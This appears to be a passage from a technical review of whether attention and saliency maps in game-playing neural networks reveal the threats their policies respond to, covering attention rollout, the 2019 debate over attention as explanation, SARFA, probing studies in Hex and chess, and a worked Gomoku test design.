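This method would expose a sink on a game board, but it ignores direction. In the three-cell example, the transformed vectors of A, B and C could have lengths of 4, 2 and 1, and u a length of 1, with B's vector pointing in the direction that favours the block, C's pointing the opposite way, and A's almost at right angles to both. These values fit the pushes of 0.1, 2.0 and −1.0 in the table. The weighted lengths are 2.66, 0.49 and 0.09, so A stands out even more than before. A sends a lot of information, and some other move may depend on it, but it has little to do with the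 block. The map also can't show that C counts against the block, because a length can't be negative.

### Tracing attention through the layers

Abnar and Zuidema's remedy addresses mixing instead. Their method, attention rollout, follows the weights back from a late layer to the original input. At each layer they average the weights over all heads. Because each token also keeps what it already had, through the residual stream, they assume that half of its new content comes from attention and half from itself:

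Â = ½A + ½I

A is the table of averaged weights, and I is the table in which every token gives all its weight to itself. Multiplying these tables layer by layer gives each input token's share in each final token.

Suppose that in the second layer the cell for the block gives a weight of 0.8 to an empty cell, and that in the first layer this empty cell gave 0.6 to an enemy stone. Neither layer has a direct link from the stone to the block. The second layer's own map leaves the stone dark, but rollout gives it a share of

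(½ × 0.8) × (½ × 0.6) = 0.12

On the verb task, rollout's correlation with the blanking experiment was 0.71 in the sixth layer, compared with 0.29 for the raw weights. A variant called attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could pass through them, reached 0.70. Rollout helped little on a model that classifies the sentiment of sentences. For that model, Abnar and Zuidema used a different measure of importance, based on how sensitive the output was to each word, and the correlation was 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout. They warned that the method rests on many simplifying assumptions.

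Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) point out in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* that the calculation leaves out the value and output matrices, the feed-forward networks and the rescaling between layers. Rollout therefore counts attention to a sink in full at every layer, even if the sink's value vector is empty. The half-and-half split is also a convention, so rollout gives a head's output and what the token already held equal weight even when the output is tiny by comparison.

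Biccari and colleagues also describe how rollout maps can become less dependent on the query token as depth increases. They measure this dependence with a coefficient κ, which is half the largest total difference between the maps of any two query tokens. κ is 0 when all the maps are the same and 1 when at least two tokens draw on entirely separate parts of the input. In the extreme case of a chess network that spreads its attention evenly over the board, each layer would halve κ. After 15 layers it would be 1/32,768, and all 64 query squares would have practically the same map. Real heads are more selective, so κ may fall much more slowly, but it did fall with depth in the networks that Biccari and colleagues trained to predict people's age from metabolic measurements. In a deep game network, the rollout map for the blocking cell might differ little from the map for a cell on the other side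 of the board.

Rollout also stops before the network chooses between its outputs. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that in image classifiers, rollout gives the same picture whichever class has the highest score. In a board game, the picture for a given square therefore doesn't depend on u. If a player could use the same square to block a threat or to capture a pawn with a different piece, the square's rollout map would be the same for both moves.

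### Splitting a move's score by source square

The contribution formula, αᵢⱼ (f(xⱼ) · u), avoids several of these problems. It includes the value vector and its direction, it is specific to one move, and it can be negative. Researchers can also apply it to a later component other than the policy by replacing u with the direction that activates that component. Lin and colleagues did something similar with sparse attention features, which are simpler units trained to stand in for Leela's attention heads. In one position, they traced a queen's mating move on h7 to a bishop on d3 that protects that square. When they cut the link from d3 to h7 in three of these features, the probability of the move fell from 28.75% to 23.35%.

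The formula treats the weights as fixed, but a stone can also influence a move by changing them. Suppose B's score is high only because of an enemy stone at D, which an earlier layer has recorded in the token of the blocking cell. Without the stone at D, the head would ignore B and the push towards the block would disappear. The formula still gives B all the credit. It also assigns credit to tokens rather than stones, so if B's token already contains information from elsewhere, the split doesn't show where that information came from.

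Later layers add another difficulty, especially for double threats. Suppose two enemy rows each add 0.4 to an internal value, and a later feed-forward unit outputs only the amount by which this value exceeds 0.5. Together the rows produce an output of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, but either row alone produces nothing. If a researcher removes one row at a time, each removal lowers the output by the full 0.3, so the two effects add up to twice the actual output. The network is responding to the combination, and there is no correct way to divide that response between the rows.

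## The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, researchers who work on language argued publicly about whether attention weights explain what a network does. The reasoning in dispute has three steps:

1. For a given input, the network gives some items far more weight than others.
2. The items with the most weight are the ones that mattered for the output.
3. So a map of the weights explains the output.

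In Gomoku, the argument for attention as explanation is that when an attention head puts most of its weight on an opponent's row, that row mattered to the agent's decision, so the attention map explains why the agent blocked it.

Most of the experiments used small text classifiers. In these, a recurrent network reads the text word by word in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of the vectors, and a last layer turns the average into a prediction, such as whether a film review is positive. Each text therefore has one attention map, whereas a chess position has thousands.

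### Whether the differences in weight matter

Step 1 is true of almost any trained network, but it supports the argument only if the network's performance depends on the differences. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, tested this by training classifiers with all attention weights fixed to be equal. On separating business news from world news, equal weights had an F1 score of 0.960 and learned weights 0.964, where 1 is perfect. On telling hockey posts from baseball posts, the scores were 0.934 and 0.942. The largest gap was in recognising diabetes from hospital records, where equal weights scored 0.706 and learned weights 0.775. They dropped the first two tasks from their other experiments because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

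They also trained eight copies of the classifier from different random starting values. The copies produced similar attention weights on single sentences from film reviews, but their weights varied a great deal on the records of patients without diabetes. Each map might still be faithful to its own copy, but a reader who has only one map can't tell which parts come from the task and which from the random start.

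### Whether high weight marks what mattered

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, which measures how sharply the output responds to a tiny change in the word's input. The other was leave-one-out, which removes the word and records how much the output changes. They ranked the words of each text by attention and by each of these measures, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ:

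τ = (pairs of words in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. On full-length film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37, so the two rankings put about 68% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Across all tasks, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leave-one-out.

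One objection is that a long text contains many irrelevant words, and their arbitrary ranking could lower τ. Jain and Wallace accepted this possibility. But gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention, and noise from irrelevant words should have lowered that agreement too. Jain and Wallace also said that neither gradients nor leave-one-out should be treated as the truth about what mattered.

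Replacing the recurrent network with a layer that processes each word separately improved the agreement a lot. On the film reviews, τ rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. This suggests that much of the problem came from the recurrent network mixing information between words. It can put information about any word into the vector of any other, so a weight on the vector for "waste" may reflect information about other words.

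In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, whatever those vectors contain. To remove a vector, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the others to add up to 1, which has the same effect as masking it before the softmax. Removing the vector with the highest weight usually changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one, which supports step 2. But in their main classifiers, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84% to 90% of the test texts, depending on the dataset. This surprised them, because these classifiers typically spread their final attention over ten sentences or fewer. It may be partly because the same clue often appears several times in a text.

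They then removed items one at a time, starting with the highest attention weight, until the predicted class changed, and repeated the test in order of gradient. If attention identified the items that mattered, removing them in its order should have changed the decision quickly. For every classifier that mixed information between words before attention, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. Decisions changed after fewer removals when each word's vector could draw only on its close neighbours, and with no mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

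Wiegreffe and Pinter found evidence in favour of step 2 by giving one network's weights to another. They built a simple classifier that processes each word without its context, and made it combine the words using fixed weights from various sources. These were its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
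| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the recurrent classifier | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |

The recurrent classifier's attention weights can't have been arbitrary, because the simple classifier performed better with them than with the weights it learned itself. They picked out words that are useful for the task, but this doesn't show that the recurrent classifier relied on those words.

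### Whether the map explains the output

Jain and Wallace challenged step 3 by changing the map and checking whether the output changed with it. In one example, the classifier gave a hostile film review a score of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive, and the attention map highlighted the word "waste". When they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times, the score typically moved by 0.006. They then searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the score by no more than 0.01, and found a set that highlighted "was" and left the score at 0.01. They argued that if both maps fit the same output, presenting either one as the reason for it is misleading.

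In every dataset, there were many cases where moving the attention weights did little to change the prediction. But for patients whom the classifier identified as diabetic, moving the weights usually did change it, probably because a few words in the record were enough to reveal the diagnosis.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that no network had produced these altered weights. A classifier computes its weights with a component trained together with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace had disconnected that component and chosen new weights for each text separately. A film review in their data averages 179 words and the output is a single number, so one would expect many combinations of weights to produce the same number. To show that a different map is a real alternative, one has to train a network that computes such maps for all texts by the same rule.

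So they tried to train one. Its training minimised

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where ŷₐ and αₐ are the new network's predictions and attention weights, and ŷ_b and α_b are the original's. TVD measures how far apart the predictions are, and KL how far apart the weights are. A larger λ therefore pushes the new network harder towards different maps, at the risk of different predictions.

On full film reviews, one such network matched the original's F1 score (0.906 against 0.902), while its maps differed from the original's by 0.405 on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69. A trainable network can therefore reach nearly the same predictions with quite different attention, so a weaker form of Jain and Wallace's objection still holds. However, the maps were less extreme than the hand-altered ones, and most worked poorly as weights for the simple classifier. On full reviews, the classifier's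 score fell from 0.905 with the original weights to 0.700 with weights from a trained alternative. The anemia records were the exception, with no drop in score.

The alternative network's attention weights guided the simple classifier poorly, but they may still have correctly marked the vectors that the alternative network used. That network still classified reviews well, perhaps because its recurrent layer had moved the useful information into the vectors of other words. The simple classifier has no recurrent layer, so the same weights would not help it.

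Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected to the idea that an explanation has to be the only one, since a map can offer one plausible account of a decision even if others exist. But they agreed that people who want the single faithful account from attention should be cautious. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on which kind of explanation a reader expects from the map.

### Using saliency instead

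Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone would use attention to find out which inputs mattered, when saliency methods such as gradients and leave-one-out exist for that purpose. These methods measure the effect of each part of the input on the output through every layer of the network, whereas an attention weight describes only one step. Computation is no great obstacle, since a gradient takes only one extra pass through the network. Researchers had even been judging attention by how well it agreed with gradients, which made using attention harder to defend.

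Bastings and Filippova's argument is strong for the goal they had in mind, which is to help a developer find the inputs that affected a prediction. They still considered it worthwhile to study what attention does inside a network. In a board game, a saliency map might show that an enemy row affects the probability of a block, but it wouldn't show which attention head brought information about the row to the blocking cell.

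They also listed weaknesses of saliency. Removing part of an input can produce one unlike any in the training data, so the output may change because the new input is strange. A separate score for each word also can't describe how words work in combination, and double threats pose the same difficulty.

Saliency maps may not help people much either. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, divided 180 people into nine groups and showed them the predictions of a network that identifies birds in photographs. Eight groups also got explanations, each from a different method. The participants then predicted which images the network would identify correctly. The five groups with heatmaps did no better than the group with no explanation. Groups did significantly better if their explanations used concepts, such as stripes, or showed what change to the image would have altered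 the prediction.

Despite its title, the study tested heatmaps from saliency methods such as Grad-CAM and LIME, not attention weights. Its network was convolutional and had no attention layer. The result therefore counts against saliency methods, the alternative that Bastings and Filippova recommended, at least for users who aren't developers. It gives no direct evidence about attention maps, although a chess player reading a heatmap over a board has much the same task as someone reading one over a photograph.

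### What carries over to game boards

The mixing problem also applies to chess transformers, and is probably worse there, because they mix information in every layer, while the text classifiers did so only before a single attention layer.

The finding that altered weights barely change the output is less certain to carry over to board games. A hostile review usually gives many signs of hostility, so the classifier can miss some and still classify it correctly. In a Gomoku position with a single open row, one stone may decide whether the player has to block. That is closer to the diabetes records, where a few words determined the prediction and moving the weights did change it. The altered weights also had to preserve only one score, while a policy network scores dozens of moves, and a small shift can swap the top two.

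A board network has many attention heads, which can make up for one another. If a researcher changes one head's weights and the move stays the same, another head may have supplied the same information, or that information may have reached the square in an earlier layer. Serrano and Smith said that they had not tested multi-head attention or self-attention, and that these might behave differently.

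Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply also matters for board-game agents. If a researcher replaces a head's attention weights with arbitrary ones and the move changes, the network may only be reacting to a pattern it would never compute. Weights taken from another real position are a fairer replacement because the network does produce them, though they may still be inconsistent with the rest of the position.

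By 2026 the argument had moved from attention in general to particular heads and layers in large transformers, but researchers still disagreed, as the conflicting claims about chess transformers show. Zhang and colleagues' experiment on attention sinks resembles those in the original dispute, because a drastic change to the maps barely affected accuracy. The model computed the new weights itself, so this result is harder to dismiss than one based on weights chosen by hand.

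### Attention maps in video-game agents

Mott and colleagues' Atari agent receives screen information only through attention, but mixing is still a problem because it happens earlier in the network. Convolutional and recurrent layers turn the screen into a 27-by-20 grid of vectors before the four attention heads process it, and the recurrent layer carries information over from earlier frames. If that layer passes information one cell further at each step, a vector could contain information from anywhere on the screen after 26 steps.

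In one of three checks on their maps, Mott and colleagues pasted an extra fish into Seaquest, a submarine game, at a time and place where none ever appeared in training. The agent's attention went to the fish, and the agent moved towards it and fired. The shot had no effect because the fish was only an image, and the agent turned back and fired again. They took this as a sign that attention directly influences what the agent does. The test shows that the map and the behaviour both respond to a new threat. But they changed the screen and not the attention mechanism, so the test can't separate the effect of the attention weight on the fish from that of information about the fish elsewhere in the grid. Blocking attention to the fish would have tested attention's influence more directly.

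The next check was to set every weight below a tenth of the head's maximum to zero. The agent's scores in four games held up, so it seems to have made little use of the dark regions. This is useful evidence of a kind that few board-game studies have. But it doesn't show that the brightest region mattered most, because all the bright regions stayed in place.

The last check compared attention with perturbation saliency. They blurred the screen around one point at a time and measured the change in the policy π:

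S = ½ ‖π(blurred screen) − π(original screen)‖²

Mott and colleagues also tested which points affected the agent's value estimate, its prediction of how well it will do. In Ms. Pacman, the points that affected the policy lay close to the player and matched one attention head's map, while the points that affected the value estimate matched the map of another head, which followed possible paths further ahead. So a head's map can highlight something that affects the value estimate without much affecting the agent's next move. Mott and colleagues judged these matches by eye and reported no measure of how close they were.

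A later study found a map that didn't match the agent's behaviour. In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Security Games with Real-Time Information*, Sharma, Dickerson and Tokekar (2022) trained an agent to patrol a 7×7 grid, where it has to catch a poacher and remove snares but sees only the footprints it has come across. The agent has one map for its policy and another for its value estimate. When the input was a colour picture of the grid, the policy map missed the regions that influenced the patroller's actions. The map was clearer when the input was a stack of 20 grids, each recording one kind of fact. In one position where the patroller could have gone left or down, it went down, as the map had indicated.

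The two versions played about equally well, so good play didn't guarantee a readable map. The second kind of input resembles what AlphaZero-style networks receive, which is mildly encouraging for board games. But Sharma and colleagues judged the maps by eye too, and the maps are masks, which give each cell its own value between 0 and 1 without requiring the values to add up to 1.

### Testing stories about saliency

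*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how often researchers test claims that use saliency or attention maps as evidence. It collected 46 such claims from 90 papers on game-playing agents and similar systems. Researchers had backed up only three with further experiments, and none of the nine claims about attention maps was among them.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three stories, using convolutional agents without attention. They changed the state of the game, so the agent always received an image the game could have produced. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and people often say that agents learn to aim for a tunnel through the wall. The saliency map highlighted a tunnel, but when the researchers moved the bricks sideways to shift the tunnel, the highlighting didn't reliably follow it.

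The other two stories came from Amidar, a maze game with enemies. The agent's maps highlighted the displayed score. Changing the score made the agent play worse, so the agent did depend on it in some way, but the score's saliency hardly changed. The drop in performance correlated only weakly with the change in saliency, at 0.041 to 0.274.

The third story is the closest to a test of threats. Enemies near the player seemed to have higher saliency, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot and evade them. In 1,000 frames of play, only two of the five enemies showed a statistically clear link between distance and saliency, one positive and one negative. When Atrey and colleagues moved enemies closer or further away, the correlations were all between −0.063 and 0.039, so the pattern people had noticed wasn't there.

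The study disproved the claim that an enemy's saliency indicates how near it is, and a reader could easily make the same mistake with an attention map of a chess king and the pieces around it. The study doesn't show that the agent ignored danger, because it measured distance in rows and columns, and an enemy two rows away may be harmless if no passage connects it to the player.

### Saliency for chess moves

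Making a saliency map of a chess position also requires choosing which output to measure. Removing White's queen sharply worsens White's prospects whatever move White makes, so the queen looks important even if it has nothing to do with the move in question. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) introduces a method called SARFA to correct for this.

SARFA uses Q(s, a), the result the agent expects from move a in position s. For the chosen move â, it first converts these values into a share:

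P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

It then removes one piece, which gives a new position s′, and calculates the drop Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â). If the removal lowers the value of every move equally, Δp is zero, which takes care of the queen. Next, it compares the shares of all the other moves among themselves before and after the removal. The difference D between them is 0 if nothing changed, and SARFA converts it to K = 1/(1 + D). The piece's score combines the two numbers:

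S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Suppose that removing a knight lowers the move's share from 0.6 to 0.2, so Δp is 0.4. If the other moves keep their relative shares, K is 1 and the knight scores 0.57. If the removal also changes those relative shares so much that D is 4, K falls to 0.2 and the score falls to 0.27.

This correction can lower the score of the piece that makes a threat. Suppose an enemy rook threatens mate and only one move prevents it. All the other moves lose, so they have about the same value. Without the rook, some of them are good and others poor, so D rises and the rook's score falls, even though the rook is the reason for the defence. The reduction may be small, and SARFA did well in one Go position of this kind, where four white stones threatened three black ones and Black moved to surround the attackers. The map highlighted the four white stones and the black stones near them.

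Puri and colleagues tested the method on people by giving 15 chess puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000. Without a map, the players solved 56.67% of the puzzles. With SARFA's maps they solved 72.41%, and slightly faster. Maps from two older saliency methods lowered the figure to 40.84% and 24.60%, so a misleading map was worse than none. (The paper's text describes the maps behind the lowest figure as marginally better than no map, which contradicts its own numbers.)

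In another test, three strong players marked the pieces that mattered in each of 100 puzzles. SARFA's scores had an AUC of 0.92, so a marked piece would score higher than an unmarked one about 92% of the time.

Both tests measure whether the maps are plausible and useful to players. The strong players marked what matters for the correct move, but an engine could find that move for other reasons. The engine was Stockfish, which searches many moves ahead, so the maps describe the result of a search and not what a policy network computes in one pass. SARFA also works only by removing pieces, so it can't mark an empty square. In Gomoku it could highlight the stones of an enemy row but not the open end that makes the row dangerous.

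Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, came closer to testing whether saliency is faithful. The dissertation describes SARFA but tests only seven other methods, using the value network of an AlphaZero-style agent for Breakthrough, in which a player wins by getting a piece to the far side of the board. Pálsson removed the piece that each method ranked highest and let the agent play the game out against itself. In balanced positions, the player to move normally won 51% of games. Removing the piece ranked highest by occlusion, which scores each piece by taking it off the board, lowered that to 31%. Removing the piece ranked highest by the plain gradient lowered it only to 49%, so that piece hardly mattered.

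Occlusion did much worse when Pálsson checked how much saliency each method gave to the piece that was about to win, in positions four moves before the end (counting both players' moves). It came last of the seven methods. SARFA also removes pieces one at a time, but it measures the effect on a particular move instead of the value estimate, so Pálsson's results don't settle how reliable SARFA is.

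## What it would take for a map to show a threat the policy answers

To check whether an attention map shows a threat, a researcher first has to determine, without using the network, whether the position contains one. The usual way is to suppose the player to move passes and see what the opponent can do with the free move.

### The pass test

Yoshizoe, Kishimoto and Müller, in *Lambda Depth-first Proof Number Search and its Application to Go*, describe a threat as "a move that, if ignored, leads to a quick win". They use a definition by Thomsen that also measures how direct the threat is:

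- A win of order 0 is a single move that reaches the goal.
- An attacker's move is a threat of order n if, should the defender pass, the attacker could then win using only threats of a lower order.
- A defender's move answers the threat if it leaves the attacker without such a win.

In ordinary Gomoku, a row of four with an open end is a threat of order 1, because the attacker wins on the next move if the defender passes. A row of three with enough space on both sides is a threat of order 2. If the defender passes, the attacker extends it to a four with two open ends, and one stone can't block both. A three therefore needs an immediate answer even though it is two moves from winning. According to *Go-Moku and Threat-Space Search*, by Allis, van den Herik and Huntjens, the defender has two or three ways to block it, depending on the space around the row.

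The goal of a threat has to be fixed in advance, because an opponent given a free move can nearly always gain something. In chess, the goal could be checkmate on the next move, as in the probes of McGrath and colleagues, or the capture of a queen. A program can then label thousands of positions without anyone looking at an attention map.

The test fails in zugzwang, where a player is in trouble only because they have to move. Passing would save them, so the test finds no threat. Zugzwang can happen in chess but not in Hex or in the simple form of Gomoku used below, where an extra stone never hurts its owner.

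### Five facts that can come apart

When someone says that a map shows the threat a policy answered, they are claiming five things:

1. The threat exists, according to the pass test.
2. The network represents it, so that a probe can read it from the network's internal values.
3. The network uses that information, so that changing it inside the network changes the policy.
4. The chosen move answers the threat.
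5. The map displays it, by giving weight to the squares that make up the threat because they make up a threat.

Each of these can be true without the next. A threat can exist without the network representing it, most obviously early in training. McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero for chess concepts throughout its training, using the same set of human games each time. For many concepts, the probes began to improve only after about 32,000 of a million training steps.

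A network can also represent something without using it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns about probes. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) tested this on 24 transformers that continue chess games written as lists of moves. A probe read the position of the pieces from each model's last layer. Balogh and Jelasity then played against the models, choosing legal moves that made the probe's reading as wrong as possible. If the models relied on that reading, these moves should have often provoked illegal replies. But in all 12 models trained on random games, they provoked illegal replies in fewer games than random moves did. For one model, the rates were 54.1% and 67.3%. Balogh and Jelasity concluded that the board positions the probe read played no causal role in most of the models' predictions.

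A policy that uses the information may not choose the right move either. Detecting a threat might raise the probability of a block from 5% to 30% while another move stays at 40%. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that a chess network can even rank the right move first in a middle layer, then rank another move above it in a later layer.

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of a network that represents threats but leaves them unanswered. It examines Maia-2, a chess transformer that predicts which move a human of a given rating would play. The rating can change while the board and the network's parameters stay the same, though Maia-2 isn't an AlphaZero-style agent. The researchers collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating and finds the best move at the highest. They trained probes for 172 concepts,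 including threats to individual pieces. The probes were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating (the average standard deviation was 0.57 percentage points).

The researchers then retrained only the output layer, which turns the network's final values into move scores, training a separate copy for each concept. For ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The information needed for a better move was therefore already available to the original output layer. The experiment doesn't show what the original layer did with that information, because retraining taught the new copies to use it.

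A move can answer a threat that the map doesn't display. SigmaGo's plain CNN blocked rows without any attention maps. A move can also answer a threat by accident, for instance if the blocking cell extends the player's own row. To rule this out, a researcher has to remove the threat and check whether the policy still selects the move.

### Probes and behavioural tests in Hex

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) used one experiment to measure what an AlphaZero-style Hex agent represents and another to measure what it does. The agent plays on a 9×9 board and has a plain eight-layer feed-forward network, so it has no attention maps. They tested nine patterns known to Hex players, including the bridge, the simplest virtual connection, which has two empty cells between two stones.

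To find out whether the network represents a pattern, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards for each, about 2,000 to train a probe and 500 to test it. Boards without the pattern had the same numbers of stones, but with the stones of the pattern scattered. They also trained probes on boards whose cells they had rearranged according to a fixed rule. A rearranged board contains the same information as the original, but its shapes mean nothing in Hex. They subtracted one accuracy from the other:

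selectivity = accuracy on real boards − accuracy on rearranged boards

Without this control, the probes' high accuracy on ladders would have overstated what the network had learned about them. Selectivity was low, perhaps because ladders run along the edges of the board and so have few possible arrangements.

For the behavioural tests, Lovering and colleagues set up 100 boards per pattern so that the agent would lose if it replied wrongly. In the bridge test, White plays in one of the two cells and Black wins only by playing in the other. They needed forced positions because the agent's training rewards a win no matter how long it takes. In one position that was already won, the agent used more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 games. An agent that ignores a bridge in such a position may still understand it.

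By the end of training, the agent could use all seven patterns that show a player where to move. The other two patterns mark cells that aren't worth filling, and the agent still played useless moves in 25% of tests on those two.

The agent's behaviour began to improve before the accuracy of the probes did. Search may explain this, since it could find a correct reply before the network represented the pattern. The search began passing the tests before the policy network did, which is another reason to test attention maps against the policy's own choice of move.

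Neither experiment shows whether the network uses what the probes found. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether failing to recognise a pattern on a board leads to a mistake on that board. They also note that an agent could pass the tests for all seven patterns by interrupting any enemy chain that is about to win. However, the agent's passing rates differed somewhat between patterns, which suggests that the particular pattern matters too. Attention maps have the same problem, since different rules can produce the same map.

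### One Gomoku position and six readings

Take a 6×6 board on which four in a row wins. O moved first, and it is X's turn.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| **2** | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| **3** | X | O | O | O | · | · |
| **4** | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| **5** | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| **6** | X | · | · | · | · | · |

If X passes, O plays row 3, column 5 and wins. X has no win of its own, and only a stone on that cell stops O, so X must play there. Suppose a researcher draws one head's attention map with this cell as the query square, and it shows high attention on the three O stones.

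The head may be attending to these three stones for reasons other than the threat they pose. They are the stones nearest to the query square and the only enemy stones on the board. They also form an unbroken line of one colour that leads up to the query square. The head might attend to any line that is about to be completed, whether completing it would win the game for X or for O. Even if the head responds only to lines that O can complete, it might do so only when X's best move is to block.

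Atrey and colleagues recommend stating such a claim in three parts before testing it: what the map highlights, what the agent has learned, and what the agent does as a result. Here, the claim would be that the map highlights the three O stones because the network has learned to detect a line that O can complete, and that the agent therefore plays the fourth cell. Three changes to the board are enough to distinguish this claim from the alternatives.

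One change is to move the O in column 3 from row 3 to row 5, off the line. The stone is still two steps from the query square, counting diagonal steps, but O can no longer win on the next move. This removes only the immediate threat, and O may still have slower ones because the first player can force a win on this board.

Exchanging the colours turns the three O stones into X's, so X now wins by playing the cell where it previously had to block. The X in column 1 has to become an O, or X would already have four in a row. O moved first, so it must also have one more stone than X when it is X's turn. One solution is to add an O at row 6, column 3 and an X at row 1, column 1 to the original board. Swapping the colours of the three O's in the line and all three X's then gives a second board that also has four O's and three X's. Atrey and colleagues call a change "fat-hand" if it unintentionally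 alters something else that matters, and a change that left an impossible number of stones would be an example.

**X gets a win elsewhere.** X gets two more stones, at row 6, columns 2 and 3, and can win at row 6, column 4. O also gets two more, in the top corners, to keep the stone count right. O's threat still exists according to the pass test, but the right move for X is to win instead of blocking. For comparison, moving the X in column 2 up to row 5 removes X's win, so X has to block again.

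The table gives the result that each reading predicts for the three stones that were bright at first.

| What the head responds to | One O off the line | Colours exchanged | X can win elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby stones | Bright | Bright | Bright |
| Enemy stones | Bright | Dark | Bright |
| An unbroken line of one colour | Only column 4 bright | Bright | Bright |
| A line that either player can complete | Dark | Bright | Bright |
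| A line that the enemy can complete | Dark | Dark | Bright |
| The need to block | Dark | Dark | Dark |

No two rows are the same, so if a head follows one of these rules, we could tell which one. A real head may follow a mixture of them, or a rule nobody has thought of.

The last column also shows why a reader can't infer the move from the map. If the head detects lines that the enemy can complete, the three stones stay bright even when the policy plays on the other side of the board, so the map correctly shows a threat that the policy doesn't answer.

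Rescaled colours can mislead, so a researcher should judge whether the three stones are "bright" or "dark" by adding up their attention weights and comparing the total between boards. If the head spread its attention evenly, the total would be 3/36, or about 8%.

One position is also too few. A 6×6 board has 54 lines of four cells (18 horizontal, 18 vertical and 18 diagonal), and any of the four cells can be the empty one, which gives 54 × 4 = 216 versions of this threat. Half of them have the gap in the middle of the line, and a head that detects unbroken rows would do badly on those.

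Even a head that passes all these tests might have no effect on the move. In a network like SigmaGo's HybridNet, the convolutions can bring information about all three O stones to the blocking cell before attention begins, so the policy might block without the head. To find out, the researcher has to cut the head's attention from the blocking cell to the three stones and measure how much the log odds of the block fall. The cut also needs a control. The one that *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes for a chess network compares cutting one of a head's 4,096 weights with cutting the other 4,095.

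### Choosing the head before seeing the picture

So far the head and the query square were given. In practice, a researcher often looks through many maps and picks a convincing one, which makes coincidences likely. HybridNet has 288 maps per position. If the brightest cell of each map were random, it would fall on one of the three O stones in

288 × 3/36 = 24

of them. Suppose the researcher looks only at maps for the blocking cell. With eight heads, the chance that at least one has its brightest cell on an O stone is still 1 − (33/36)⁸, or about 50%. In the chess network with 23,040 maps per position, a coincidence with a probability of one in a thousand would occur about 23 times.

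Ranking the heads by a number instead of by eye doesn't solve this. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* shows a head that ranks first of 56 by how much attention it gives to the enemy general's location, but warns that this does not "establish its causal role" in the policy.

A researcher can choose the head on some of the 216 boards and test it on the rest, keeping rotations and reflections of a board in the same group. The researcher can also fix the query square in advance with a rule, such as always using the cell that answers the threat. Testing several heads on the same boards requires a stricter significance threshold. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of heads, so 5% becomes 0.6% for eight heads and 0.014% for the chess network's 360.

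These calculations assume that a head without any knowledge of the game produces random maps, which may make the test too easy to pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a stricter comparison, with networks whose parameters are random. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes this kind of error, but some findings in AI are stronger than chance and still no stronger than what the same method finds in an untrained network. For the Gomoku head, the researcher could take 20 randomly initialised copies of the network, pick the best head in each by the same procedure, and check whether the trained network's head does clearly better.

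### Tests for a threat reading

Before saying that a map shows a threat that the policy answers, a researcher should be able to report that:

1. A program using the pass test, and not the person reading the map, decided which positions contain the threat.
2. The head and the query square were fixed before the test positions were examined, and the head did better than the best heads of untrained networks.
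3. The weight on the threatening pieces fell when a small change removed the threat, and when the same pieces belonged to the player to move.
4. The policy network, without search, chose the answer when the threat was present and lost interest in that move when it was not.
5. Cutting the head's attention to those pieces lowered the log odds of the answer, by more than cutting a similar amount of attention elsewhere and by more than the same cut did on boards without the threat.

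## Chess attention maps that follow how pieces move

Attention heads in chess transformers often follow the moves of one type of piece. If a head follows knights and the query square is e4, its map highlights only the eight squares a knight's move away. Monroe and Chalmers found that most heads work like this in their largest network, which has 243 million parameters and 15 layers of 32 heads. They trained it on 500 million games that Leela Chess Zero played against itself. Other heads mark the opponent's queen, the squares of one colour, the opponent's pieces, or the pieces that can move to the query square.

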